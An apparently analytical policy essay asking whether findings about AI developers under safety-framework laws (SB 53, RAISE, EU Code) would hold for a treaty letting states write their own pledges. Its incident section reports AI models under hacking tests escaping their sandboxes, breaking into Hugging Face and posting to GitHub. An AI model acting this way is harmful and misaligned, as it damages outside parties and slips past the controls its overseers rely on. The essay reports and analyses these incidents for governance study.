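# Whether evidence from corporate AI safety frameworks applies to states' treaty pledges

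## The two arrangements and how evidence can be carried between them

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer describes how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. It typically names the capabilities that worry the developer (expert help with biological weapons, say), the tests that would detect them and the safeguards that would follow. The largest developers began writing these documents voluntarily. Since January 2026 legislators have started to make them compulsory, first in California, with New York and Illinois to follow, while the European Union reaches a similar result through a code of practice attached to its AI Act. These framework laws let the developer decide what to promise, but require it to publish the document or give it to a regulator, and usually to follow it.

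Some people see framework laws as a model for an international treaty on AI. States would write their own commitments, and the treaty would require them only to publish, report and submit to review. It is far from obvious whether companies' behaviour under framework laws supports such a treaty. A company that breaks its commitments may face action from a court, a regulator or its investors. A state can invoke national security, may own the capabilities it reports on, and often has no outside auditor, meaning a reviewer who sees non-public evidence and whom the state does not control. These differences make it hard to transfer evidence, that is, to use a finding about one kind of actor as evidence about another.

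### What the framework laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and earn over $500 million a year. The act, as reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), requires such a developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations that follow, the use of third-party assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters), and the dangers of the developer's internal use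 of its models. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage, in which a model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or escapes control.

The act does not set the thresholds. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, described the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, the word "whether" means that a developer that used no third-party assessors could cover the topic by saying so.

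The act imposes binding procedural duties but does not dictate what the developer promises. The developer must review its framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Each new model needs a transparency report summarising the risk assessments and their results. The developer must also send summaries of risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The Attorney General can sue over breaches, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

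Two provisions of the act affect any comparison with states. The first lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but the developer must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years. The second excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government" from the definition of catastrophic risk. The act therefore produces evidence about private developers and almost none about what a government does with a powerful model.

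New York's RAISE Act copies much of this. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the framework clause uses California's language. The act's additions are mostly procedural: a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents, a statement of who owns the developer, and a new office that can write further reporting and publication rules. Illinois's SB 315 follows the same pattern, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that its framework duty starts only in January 2028, a year after the act takes effect. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) adds that Illinois requires a yearly independent audit, while California and New York only require developers to describe how they use third parties. All three statutes share the carve-out for federal activity.

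In the European arrangement, the AI Act binds providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* presents the Code as a voluntary way for them to show compliance. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it; xAI signed only the safety chapter. Under that chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), each signatory must set its own criteria for acceptable risk, divide them into tiers, describe the safeguards each tier would call for, and estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far.

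The Code imposes more substantive requirements than the American statutes do. A framework must be "state-of-the-art", and signatories must assess certain listed risks even if they would not have chosen to. However, the Code requires less public disclosure. Signatories send the unredacted framework to the EU's AI Office within five business days of confirming it, but publish a summary only if necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

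| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2026 |
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations (a presumption) |
| Main reader of the full framework | The public | The public | The public | The AI Office |
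| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm |

The European dates come from the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The texts overlap enough that one document can serve several of them. For example, the evaluation group METR (2025) wrote an example framework that marks which clauses derive from the Code and which from SB 53. The texts also cover very few companies. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that the EU's duties would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. Anything learned about companies from these laws will therefore come from a few firms, most of them very rich.

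### The hybrid treaty

Under a hybrid treaty, states would set their own commitments but have binding procedural duties. A hypothetical country, Norland, has one large AI company and a defence laboratory that trains its own models. Norland pledges that nobody on its territory will put into use a model that gives novices substantial help in making a biological weapon until the national AI institute has tested the safeguards. The treaty obliges Norland to publish this pledge by a set date, renew it every two years with reasons for any change, report incidents within 30 days and answer questions from a review panel. Norland decides what counts as "substantial" help and whether "nobody" includes the defence laboratory. It could have limited the pledge to companies and still met every duty in the treaty.

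The design comes from climate policy. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each party writes its own climate plan, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and must renew it every five years. Diplomats call the general arrangement "pledge and review", in which each party states what it will do and the other parties or an outside body examine it. Such a pledge has an odd legal status because a treaty requires the state to make it, but the state alone chooses its content. In *Nationally Determined Contributions Post-Global Stocktake*, Minnerop coins the term "prescribed qualified unilateral acts" for NDCs and observes that many people see letting states determine their own contributions as a major weakness of the Agreement.

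Several authors have suggested something similar for AI. The closest match is *Towards a Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons From the Paris Agreement* (2026), a paper on the website of the National University of Singapore's law faculty. It proposes a "hybrid governance framework", arguing that a binding global treaty may be out of reach and that neither imposed goals nor complete freedom in setting them has worked well. Pearls and Irritations' *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* recommends voluntary commitments with regular updates and reliable measurement, and would add a lesson from nuclear non-proliferation. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* credits national target-setting with drawing in countries that the earlier Kyoto Protocol's negotiated, binding targets probably put off. Tamminen (2026), in *World Needs U.N. Convention on AI*, also argues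 from the experience of climate change.

Most treaty proposals for AI instead fix what states must do. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the field and found that most proposals would regulate any model trained above a stated amount of computation, with suggested thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. Their own proposal would let a network of national AI safety institutes pause development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would halt dangerous advances in capability. Even a proposal called "hybrid" may not let states write their own obligations. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, use the word for a convention of wide scope with specific obligations on matters where states already agree, which is nearly the opposite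 of letting each state write its own.

No government appears to have proposed a hybrid treaty for AI. The newest intergovernmental text is a declaration. The French presidency issued it on 9 November 2026 as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). The Dutch government, which classes it as a diplomatic statement, published it a day later as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). In *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Call and promised shutdown mechanisms, while the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks teeth.

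### Why people compare them, and the domestic analogy

In both arrangements, the party under the duty writes the substance of its commitments, and the law makes the process binding. But SB 53 also requires a developer to comply with what it has written, at least until it publishes a revision. A hybrid treaty in its basic form would require Norland to publish and explain its pledge, but not to keep it.

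The reasons for letting the party write its own promise also differ. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, explains that California lets companies design their own risk management, while public bodies check their claims, because AI changes quickly and the companies hold much of the expertise. Advocates of a Paris-style agreement favor self-written pledges mostly because states disagree about goals and will stay out of a treaty whose goals they dislike. California can regulate OpenAI without its consent, but a treaty needs Norland's consent, so Norland can bargain over the review as well as the pledge.

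International-relations scholars have long argued about this kind of reasoning. Hedley Bull's 1966 essay "Society and Anarchy in International Relations" discussed it as the "domestic analogy", the argument that because people need a common power over them to live in peace, states need one too. Hidemi Suganami's *The Domestic Analogy and World Order Proposals* (1989) treated it more broadly as a presumption that institutions which keep order within states should also be built between them, and traced it through plans for world order from the early nineteenth century onwards.

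The analogy has decent support. Most of what anyone knows about making rules work comes from inside states, and international law has borrowed from private law for centuries, treating treaties rather like contracts. Companies also resemble states more than individuals do, because they are large organisations with internal factions and legal departments, and they closely watch a small number of rivals. With AI, the promises also concern the same things. Norland's institute would test the same sort of model as a company does, with the same immature methods.

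Bull objected that states differ from persons in relevant ways. They are less vulnerable to sudden destruction and far more unequal in strength, and they keep some order among themselves through diplomacy, law and the balance of power, without any government above them. A finding that depends on a regulator may therefore not hold for a hybrid treaty, but states may also keep promises for reasons that no company has, such as fear that a neighbour will drop its own pledge in return.

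People who used the domestic analogy traditionally wanted to copy domestic government as well as domestic law. The hybrid treaty copies the framework law but leaves out the attorney general, so even someone who accepts the analogy could object that the treaty lacks the enforcer that makes the law work. Villalobos and Maas make a related complaint that many proposals for international AI institutions rest on light analogies and risk "inappropriate institutional mimicry". Their complaint doesn't show that every such analogy fails. Some findings about companies may depend on an enforcer, meaning a body that can investigate and punish a party without its consent, and others may not, so it makes sense to assess each finding separately.

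### Four questions for each finding

Philosophers of science have worked on the same problem in medicine and development aid. In *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie stress "support factors", the other conditions a cause needs to produce its effect. One of their cases is a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that taught mothers about feeding children and supplied extra food. A similar programme in Bangladesh achieved little, partly, on their account, because in many households men did the shopping and mothers-in-law controlled the food, so the mothers could not act on what they were taught. The Indian result was sound, but it depended on who bought and controlled the food at home, a condition nobody had written into the programme.

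Daniel Steel's *Across the Boundaries* (2008) addresses a problem with applying evidence from one population to another. Showing that two populations are alike requires studying both, but a researcher who already knew enough about the second would not need the first. Steel proposes learning how the cause works in the population one can study, then comparing the two only at the steps where they are likely to differ. For example, aflatoxin, a mould poison, causes liver cancer much more readily in rats than in mice. Toxicologists could judge which animal was the better guide to humans by comparing how rat, mouse and human livers process the poison, without first testing it on people. For companies and states, the steps most likely to differ are who can see the evidence and who can punish a breach.

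Four questions follow from this work:

1. What produced the finding among companies?
2. Is that cause present among states?
3. Does some force peculiar to states push the other way?
4. Is there direct evidence about states?

Good direct evidence can outweigh the answers to the other three questions, since it makes the inference from companies unnecessary. For AI pledges, however, this evidence will usually come from treaties on other subjects, such as climate or weapons, and applying it to AI requires a separate inference.

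The answers lead to one of four verdicts. A finding *holds* if its cause also operates among states and nothing specific to states blocks it. It *holds only with a substitute for the missing cause* if a treaty would have to supply something that companies get from their surroundings, such as an enforcer. It *does not hold* if no plausible substitute exists, if an opposing force is too strong, or if direct evidence contradicts it. It is *untested* if too little is known to choose among the other three, so this verdict does not mean that the finding fails to hold.

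Suppose every large developer in California publishes its safety framework on time. The threat of a lawsuit might explain this, but habit and low cost might explain it just as well, since the California legislature found in SB 53 that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry practice before the law required it. A developer that published its first framework only after the law took effect would be better evidence that the threat of a lawsuit changes behavior.

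If companies published on time because they feared a lawsuit, that cause is missing for Norland, which has no attorney general above it. The verdict would then be "holds only with a substitute", and the treaty would need another penalty for lateness, perhaps the loss of a vote or of shared technical help. If companies published on time because publishing is easy, the cause is present, and the finding holds for publishing something on time. It would not follow that Norland's pledge mentions the defence laboratory. A precise threshold might also show rivals what the laboratory's models can do, and Norland could respond by publishing late or vaguely. The dates on which governments have filed their climate plans are direct evidence of whether states publish on time, though a climate plan gives away fewer military secrets.

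## What is known about companies under the framework laws

The oldest framework law has been in force for less than a year, so the longest record of how AI companies treat their safety promises comes from the period before it, when those promises were voluntary. In 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments from fifteen AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included red-teaming (having people attack a model to find its flaws), watermarking and protecting model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke them into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the text. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met.

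The companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero here means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not necessarily that the company broke its promise. The companies promised to report publicly in only one of the eight commitments, and a company with good security has some reason to keep the details private. Several signatories also build few models of their own and so have few weights to protect. The 17% figure therefore reflects a lack of disclosure at least as much as neglect, and a defence laboratory would have even stronger reasons not to disclose. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the scheme's design, which included no way to monitor the promises or report the results to the public.

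Framework laws supply part of what was missing, so it would be useful to compare companies' behaviour before and after them, but the evidence for doing so is poor. About a dozen firms have published safety frameworks, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers roughly five to eight companies. There is no control group, because the biggest developers all came under the law on the same day, and most of them are also subject to EU rules. Nearly all the evidence consists of documents that companies chose to publish and complaints from their critics.

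*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) is the closest thing to a before-and-after test of SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires developers to justify material changes to their frameworks. It compares successive public versions of twelve developers' frameworks clause by clause, with AI models doing much of the coding. Companies' own accounts of their revisions failed to clearly identify 60% of the material changes in three revisions finished before that date, and 67% in five later ones. Eight revisions are too few to support much of a conclusion, but they give no sign that the duty has made changes easier for outsiders to follow.

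With those limits in mind, the record supports six findings, some much better than others.

### 1. The large developers published, mostly by updating what they had

Six large developers had a framework online when SB 53 took effect, and each had published a new version or a new document by the end of May 2026. The dates below come from Zhu, whose collection also includes documents that companies published alongside their main frameworks.

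| Company | Main framework before the law | First new text for 2026 | Separate document for the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, May 2025 | Frontier Compliance Framework, 19 December 2025 | Yes |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, 30 December 2025 | No |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | Same framework, updated February 2026 | None in the collection |
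| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, 7 April 2026 | None in the collection |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, September 2025 | Version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | None in the collection |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, 28 May 2026 | Yes |

Anthropic was the first major company to set out how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). xAI followed eleven days later with a framework that it declared compliant with SB 53 (xAI 2025), which it replaced at the end of June (xAI 2026). OpenAI published its document for the law almost five months after the law took effect, but it may not have been late, because its Preparedness Framework was already public and may have served in the meantime. When a watchdog accused OpenAI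 of breaking SB 53 in February, both sides argued about the wording of that older document. For Google, Meta and Microsoft, the dates show which texts existed, but not which one each company would present to the Attorney General.

The most likely cause is habit. All six companies had published frameworks before any statute required it, so none is the useful case of a developer that first published because it had to. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs before the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where the major American developers promised to maintain and follow such frameworks. xAI, Meta and Microsoft followed in February 2025. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, describes the law as formalising practices "that responsible labs already voluntarily follow".

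xAI comes nearest to it. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, writes for the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that has accused several of these companies of breaking their own rules. On her account, xAI issued a draft made largely of placeholders in February 2025 and produced a fuller version six months after the deadline it had accepted in Seoul. It then met the statutory deadline with two days to spare. That looks like an effect of the law on timing, though a cheap one to produce, since Zhu counted only nine material changes between the August and December texts.

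Another rough comparison is whether companies have updated their frameworks. Five of the twelve developers in Zhu's collection have never issued a second numbered or dated version. Three of these, Cohere, G42 and Magic, are smaller companies, as one would expect if the laws drive big companies to update. But the other two, Amazon and NVIDIA, are large.

### 2. The frameworks are vague

In December 2025 the research group SaferAI published the most detailed scoring of these documents, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It scores twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. The paper gives a score for each company on each criterion, 780 in all, with the supporting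 passages and the researchers' reasons.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the highest score any company achieved on each criterion. The peer ceiling was 54%, three times the median.

These scores are low, but the standard is severe. Nuclear operators have had decades to learn what to document, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also scored whether a text contains commitments, which reveals little about whether the company acts on them, so a careful company with a thin document would score badly.

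Immature science may well explain why even the peer ceiling is only 54%. It is a poor explanation for the gap between 18% and 54%, because for every point in that gap some competitor has already written the stronger commitment. The gap is also widest where the science matters least. On governance, meaning who decides and who checks them, the median was 20% and the ceiling 75%, whereas on risk analysis the figures were 17% and 39%. A company can name an executive in charge of risk without a breakthrough in measurement, yet the median score for having one was zero. Some of the gap is probably reasonable, though, because adopting every good practice at once would cost more than adopting any one of them, and a clause that suits Microsoft may not suit a startup.

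The wording matters more for a treaty than the total scores do. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for big decisions like pausing development. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate. Outsiders can't predict from such wording what a company will do, and will struggle to show afterwards that it departed from the text.

SaferAI scored texts from before SB 53 took effect, so its figures are a baseline for the laws. Later evidence is more limited but consistent with those figures. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines approached, but that the frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision-making authority. *Google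 DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on Google's April update, welcomes a higher security standard but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment with little external accountability. Later revisions have also loosened more commitments than they tightened. Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments that Zhu traced, 230 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment.

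A precise limit can still be lenient. xAI's December framework sets two numerical limits for releasing a model. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own knowledge under pressure. The second limit is clear, but a model that lies 49% of the time would meet it. The framework also lists things xAI "may" publish and benchmarks it "may" use.

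Companies write vaguely because they value discretion when they do not know what their next model will be able to do, and because nobody with authority has demanded more precision. SB 53 requires developers to describe their thresholds but does not set any. It also gives them a reason to be vague, since a specific promise is easier to break and easier for a prosecutor to prove broken. But companies were writing vaguely before any prosecutor could act on the text, so fear of lawsuits cannot be the original cause. The wish for discretion would affect Norland just as much.

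### 3. Two companies wrote a separate document for the law

According to its opening, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's statutory framework for California and the public summary of a fuller document for the EU. OpenAI also keeps its Preparedness Framework as its own approach to the most serious risks, including where its practices "go beyond current legal requirements".

The two documents sort risks differently. OpenAI lists four categories in the governance framework: cyber offence, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It sets three tiers of severity for each category except manipulation, which has no tiers and for which it describes its approach as exploratory. It also calls the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", except those for AI that improves itself. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates,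 and the company promises to publish material changes, with justifications, within 30 days.

Anthropic had done the same thing five months earlier. It announced that its Frontier Compliance Framework would cover SB 53 and other regulation, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy", even where that policy goes beyond the legal requirements or differs from them. xAI instead wrote one document and declared it compliant. Two of the six companies have clearly split their promises between a compliance document and a voluntary policy, and they are the two whose voluntary policies people had studied most.

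Critics see Anthropic's compliance framework as an attempt to limit what the state can enforce. Gallagher calls it significantly thinner than the company's voluntary policy and says it sets out tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. If Gallagher is right, Anthropic is legally bound only by the weaker document and can still revise the voluntary policy freely.

There is also an innocent explanation, which is that the laws come with their own definitions. A company with an older scheme would have to rebuild it around those definitions or write a second document. The EU's Code, for example, includes harmful manipulation, which is missing from SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI gives roughly this reason, noting that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on legal compute thresholds.

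Material sometimes moves from a company's voluntary policy to its compliance framework. When Anthropic revised its voluntary policy in February 2026, it dropped a detailed passage about security audits. Zhu found a shorter counterpart in the compliance framework, where Anthropic states that it tests its security controls regularly and has them independently reviewed. That promise is less specific than the old one, but it is in the document that California can enforce. It is difficult to check how the framework reached its current wording because Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions from its portal and left only a list of what changed.

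Both explanations are probably partly true, and both depend on the law. A company that faces no penalty for breaking its written policy has little reason to keep a separate, safer text for the regulator. If a treaty required Norland only to publish and explain its pledge, Norland would have less reason to split its promises, although it might well keep a second, secret policy for other reasons.

### 4. Disputes turn on wording that the company controls

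In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project then accused the company of breaking SB 53 (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The group read the framework as requiring special safeguards, for any model with that rating, against behaviour such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and it could find no sign that OpenAI had put them in place.

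OpenAI answered that the safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed that the model lacked this ability. OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report it published with the model. OpenAI therefore both interpreted its own rule when it released the model and judged whether the model met the autonomy condition. It has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on proxy evaluations and the opinions of its own experts.

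Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that he did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that a company with an unclear rule should clarify it before the release. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

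The second dispute concerns the governance framework that OpenAI wrote for the law. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported in September that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for any of its major releases since May: the preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project counts at least three violations in the year. It stresses loss of control because the governance framework has tiers for that risk, while the Preparedness Framework, under which OpenAI did publish evaluations, does not assess it. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer governance framework explains how its practices line up with the law.

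The OpenAI framework partly supports both sides. OpenAI writes that it reviews the tiers for every category when it decides whether to accept a risk, and that it documents the results of its assessments in a report on the model. This supports the Midas Project's position, since SB 53 requires a public summary of those assessments. But OpenAI also writes that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", which a lawyer could cite to defend leaving a tier out, and no sentence plainly promises to publish a tier for each model.

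Gallagher describes a similar case at Google. In February 2026, Google released an updated reasoning mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a difficult puzzle benchmark, where the standard model had scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". Google first said that the existing evaluations applied because the mode ran on the older model, and later added that it had done further evaluations. A week afterwards it released a new model with its own documentation, and the Midas Project suspects that the mode had been running on this new model all along.

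Apart from California's suit against OpenAI, all of these cases remain accusations and denials. The Midas Project looks for breaches, so its cases can't show how often companies follow their rules. They do show how people argue about compliance when the accused company wrote the rule. The two sides often agree on the facts. For example, OpenAI agreed that GPT-5.3-Codex had a high cyber rating, and the dispute was over what OpenAI's own wording required as a result.

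This happens because the company writes the promise, interprets it and holds most of the evidence, and no independent body can settle the question before the company releases the model. Courts may eventually limit how companies can interpret their promises. Norland, which decides for itself what counts as "substantial" help with a biological weapon, would be in OpenAI's position but with no courts to limit its interpretation.

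### 5. Reporting duties miss events outside their definitions

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. OpenAI had switched off the models' usual safety filters for the test but had not told them to attack anyone outside the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its part days later.

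SB 53 requires developers to report any "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that this duty covers incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. One part of the statutory definition does not require injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, but only outside an evaluation designed to draw out that behaviour, and only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The state decided that the Hugging Face incident did not meet the threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

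The public therefore learned of the incident from the victim and then from OpenAI's voluntary account. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. Those disclosures are to the companies' credit, but they don't show how many such events happened at developers that disclosed nothing. KQED points out that silence from Google DeepMind, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers doesn't mean that nothing happened there. Even a report under SB 53 would have gone to a state office, not directly to the public.

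In August OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. According to Constantin, it wants a definition limited to behaviour that could get past another organisation's defences and expose its confidential data. That definition closely matches July's Hugging Face incident but could miss a model that escapes without stealing anything. It might not cover a related incident that OpenAI disclosed the same week, in which another unreleased model left its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

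The defect here is in a definition that legislators wrote after bargaining with the industry and the governor, not in a company's own promise. Legislators have to guess in advance which events should be reportable, and the parties who will do the reporting have good reason to keep the list short. OpenAI's internal procedures follow the legal definition. OpenAI commits in its governance framework to investigate possible incidents and then analyse whether the law requires it to report them, so an event outside the definition can go unreported after that analysis without anyone breaking a rule.

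Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED after the incident that he still considered it a strong law. By September, Pho reported, he was arguing that Governor Newsom should have signed his earlier, broader bill. The cause is not specific to companies, so Norland's duty to report incidents within 30 days would have the same weakness. States negotiating the definition would also know which of their own activities they wanted to exclude.

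### 6. Frameworks may sometimes change conduct

This finding has the weakest evidence of the six, partly because a framework's successes are hard to observe, since nobody reports the models that a company decides not to release.

Forlini reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest rating under its Preparedness Framework, which means that the model can carry out advanced cyberattacks by itself. This suggests that OpenAI did not apply the framework cynically, because a cynical company would try to avoid such a rating, though some customers may take it as an advertisement. The rating alone doesn't establish that the framework changed OpenAI's conduct. Evidence of that would be a delay, a restriction or an extra safeguard that OpenAI would not have adopted without the rating.

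GPT-5.3-Codex is a slightly closer case. Gallagher notes that OpenAI wrote in the introduction to the model's safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards" because of the high cyber rating. So even by the Midas Project's account, the rating led to some action, and the dispute was over whether OpenAI had done everything its framework required. OpenAI also writes that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It names no model there, so outsiders can't check the claim.

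All three pieces of evidence come from OpenAI's own statements. OpenAI published the two ratings under its voluntary Preparedness Framework and published no tiers under the framework it wrote for SB 53. If the ratings did affect what OpenAI built or released, the cause may be a practice that predates the law.

A framework can also encourage worse conduct. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design Anthropic's original policy, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to them could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He does not believe that Anthropic gave in and made unreasonable judgments. Gallagher, who reports Karnofsky's account, also discusses xAI. A week after publishing its 50% limit on lying in August 2025, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, saying that the limit did not apply to a model designed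 for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. Perhaps xAI kept working on that model until it met the limit, in which case the limit had some effect, or perhaps the score was luck.

Events also shape frameworks. Constantin reports that OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules after its agents' breakout. If OpenAI's conduct later matches its framework, that may only mean that the company wrote down what it had already decided to do.

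When a framework changes a company's conduct, there are two plausible causes. One is internal routine. A written threshold requires particular people, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, to meet and make a decision they might otherwise have put off. This does not require a regulator, and Norland's defence laboratory could set up a similar committee. The other is the embarrassment of ignoring a public rule, which would have little effect in a laboratory whose rules and test results are secret.

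## Who can punish a broken or false commitment, from statutes and court cases

The Midas Project has repeatedly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, and the two sides have so far argued mostly through journalists. Only California's attorney general can sue for a penalty under the act, which is capped at $1 million per violation.

### The penalties

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets out four acts for which a large frontier developer can owe a penalty:

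1. It fails to publish or send a document that the act requires, or the document does not comply with the act.
2. It makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework.
3. It fails to report a critical safety incident.
4. It fails to comply with its own framework.

The amount depends on how severe the violation is, and only the Attorney General can sue for it.

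The act's good-faith exception covers false statements but not a developer's failure to follow its framework. For example, if OpenAI misread its own rule about autonomous models, it could owe a penalty for breaking the rule even if it sincerely believed and said that it had complied.

Every frontier developer must report critical incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk, but the penalty section applies only to large frontier developers.

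According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments meant to address opponents' concerns cut the bill's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and the Attorney General's power to change, by regulation, which developers the law covers.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to a securities filing reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (Fortune, 2026). The maximum penalty is about 0.006% of that. New York's Attorney General can seek similar penalties under the RAISE Act, up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

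The European Commission can impose much larger penalties. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, it can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent of Anthropic's revenue for that quarter alone would be $510 million. The Commission can fine a provider for breaching the Act's duties, giving it misleading information or refusing it access to a model. Breaking a promise in the provider's own framework is not itself grounds for a fine, so the Commission would have to show that the provider had also breached one of the Act's duties, such as the duty to mitigate systemic risks.

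### The powers around the fine

A $1 million penalty under SB 53 will not deter Anthropic or OpenAI from anything they badly want to do. If the threat of punishment affects these companies in California, most of it must come from other legal powers, nearly all of which are older than SB 53 and apply to any business.

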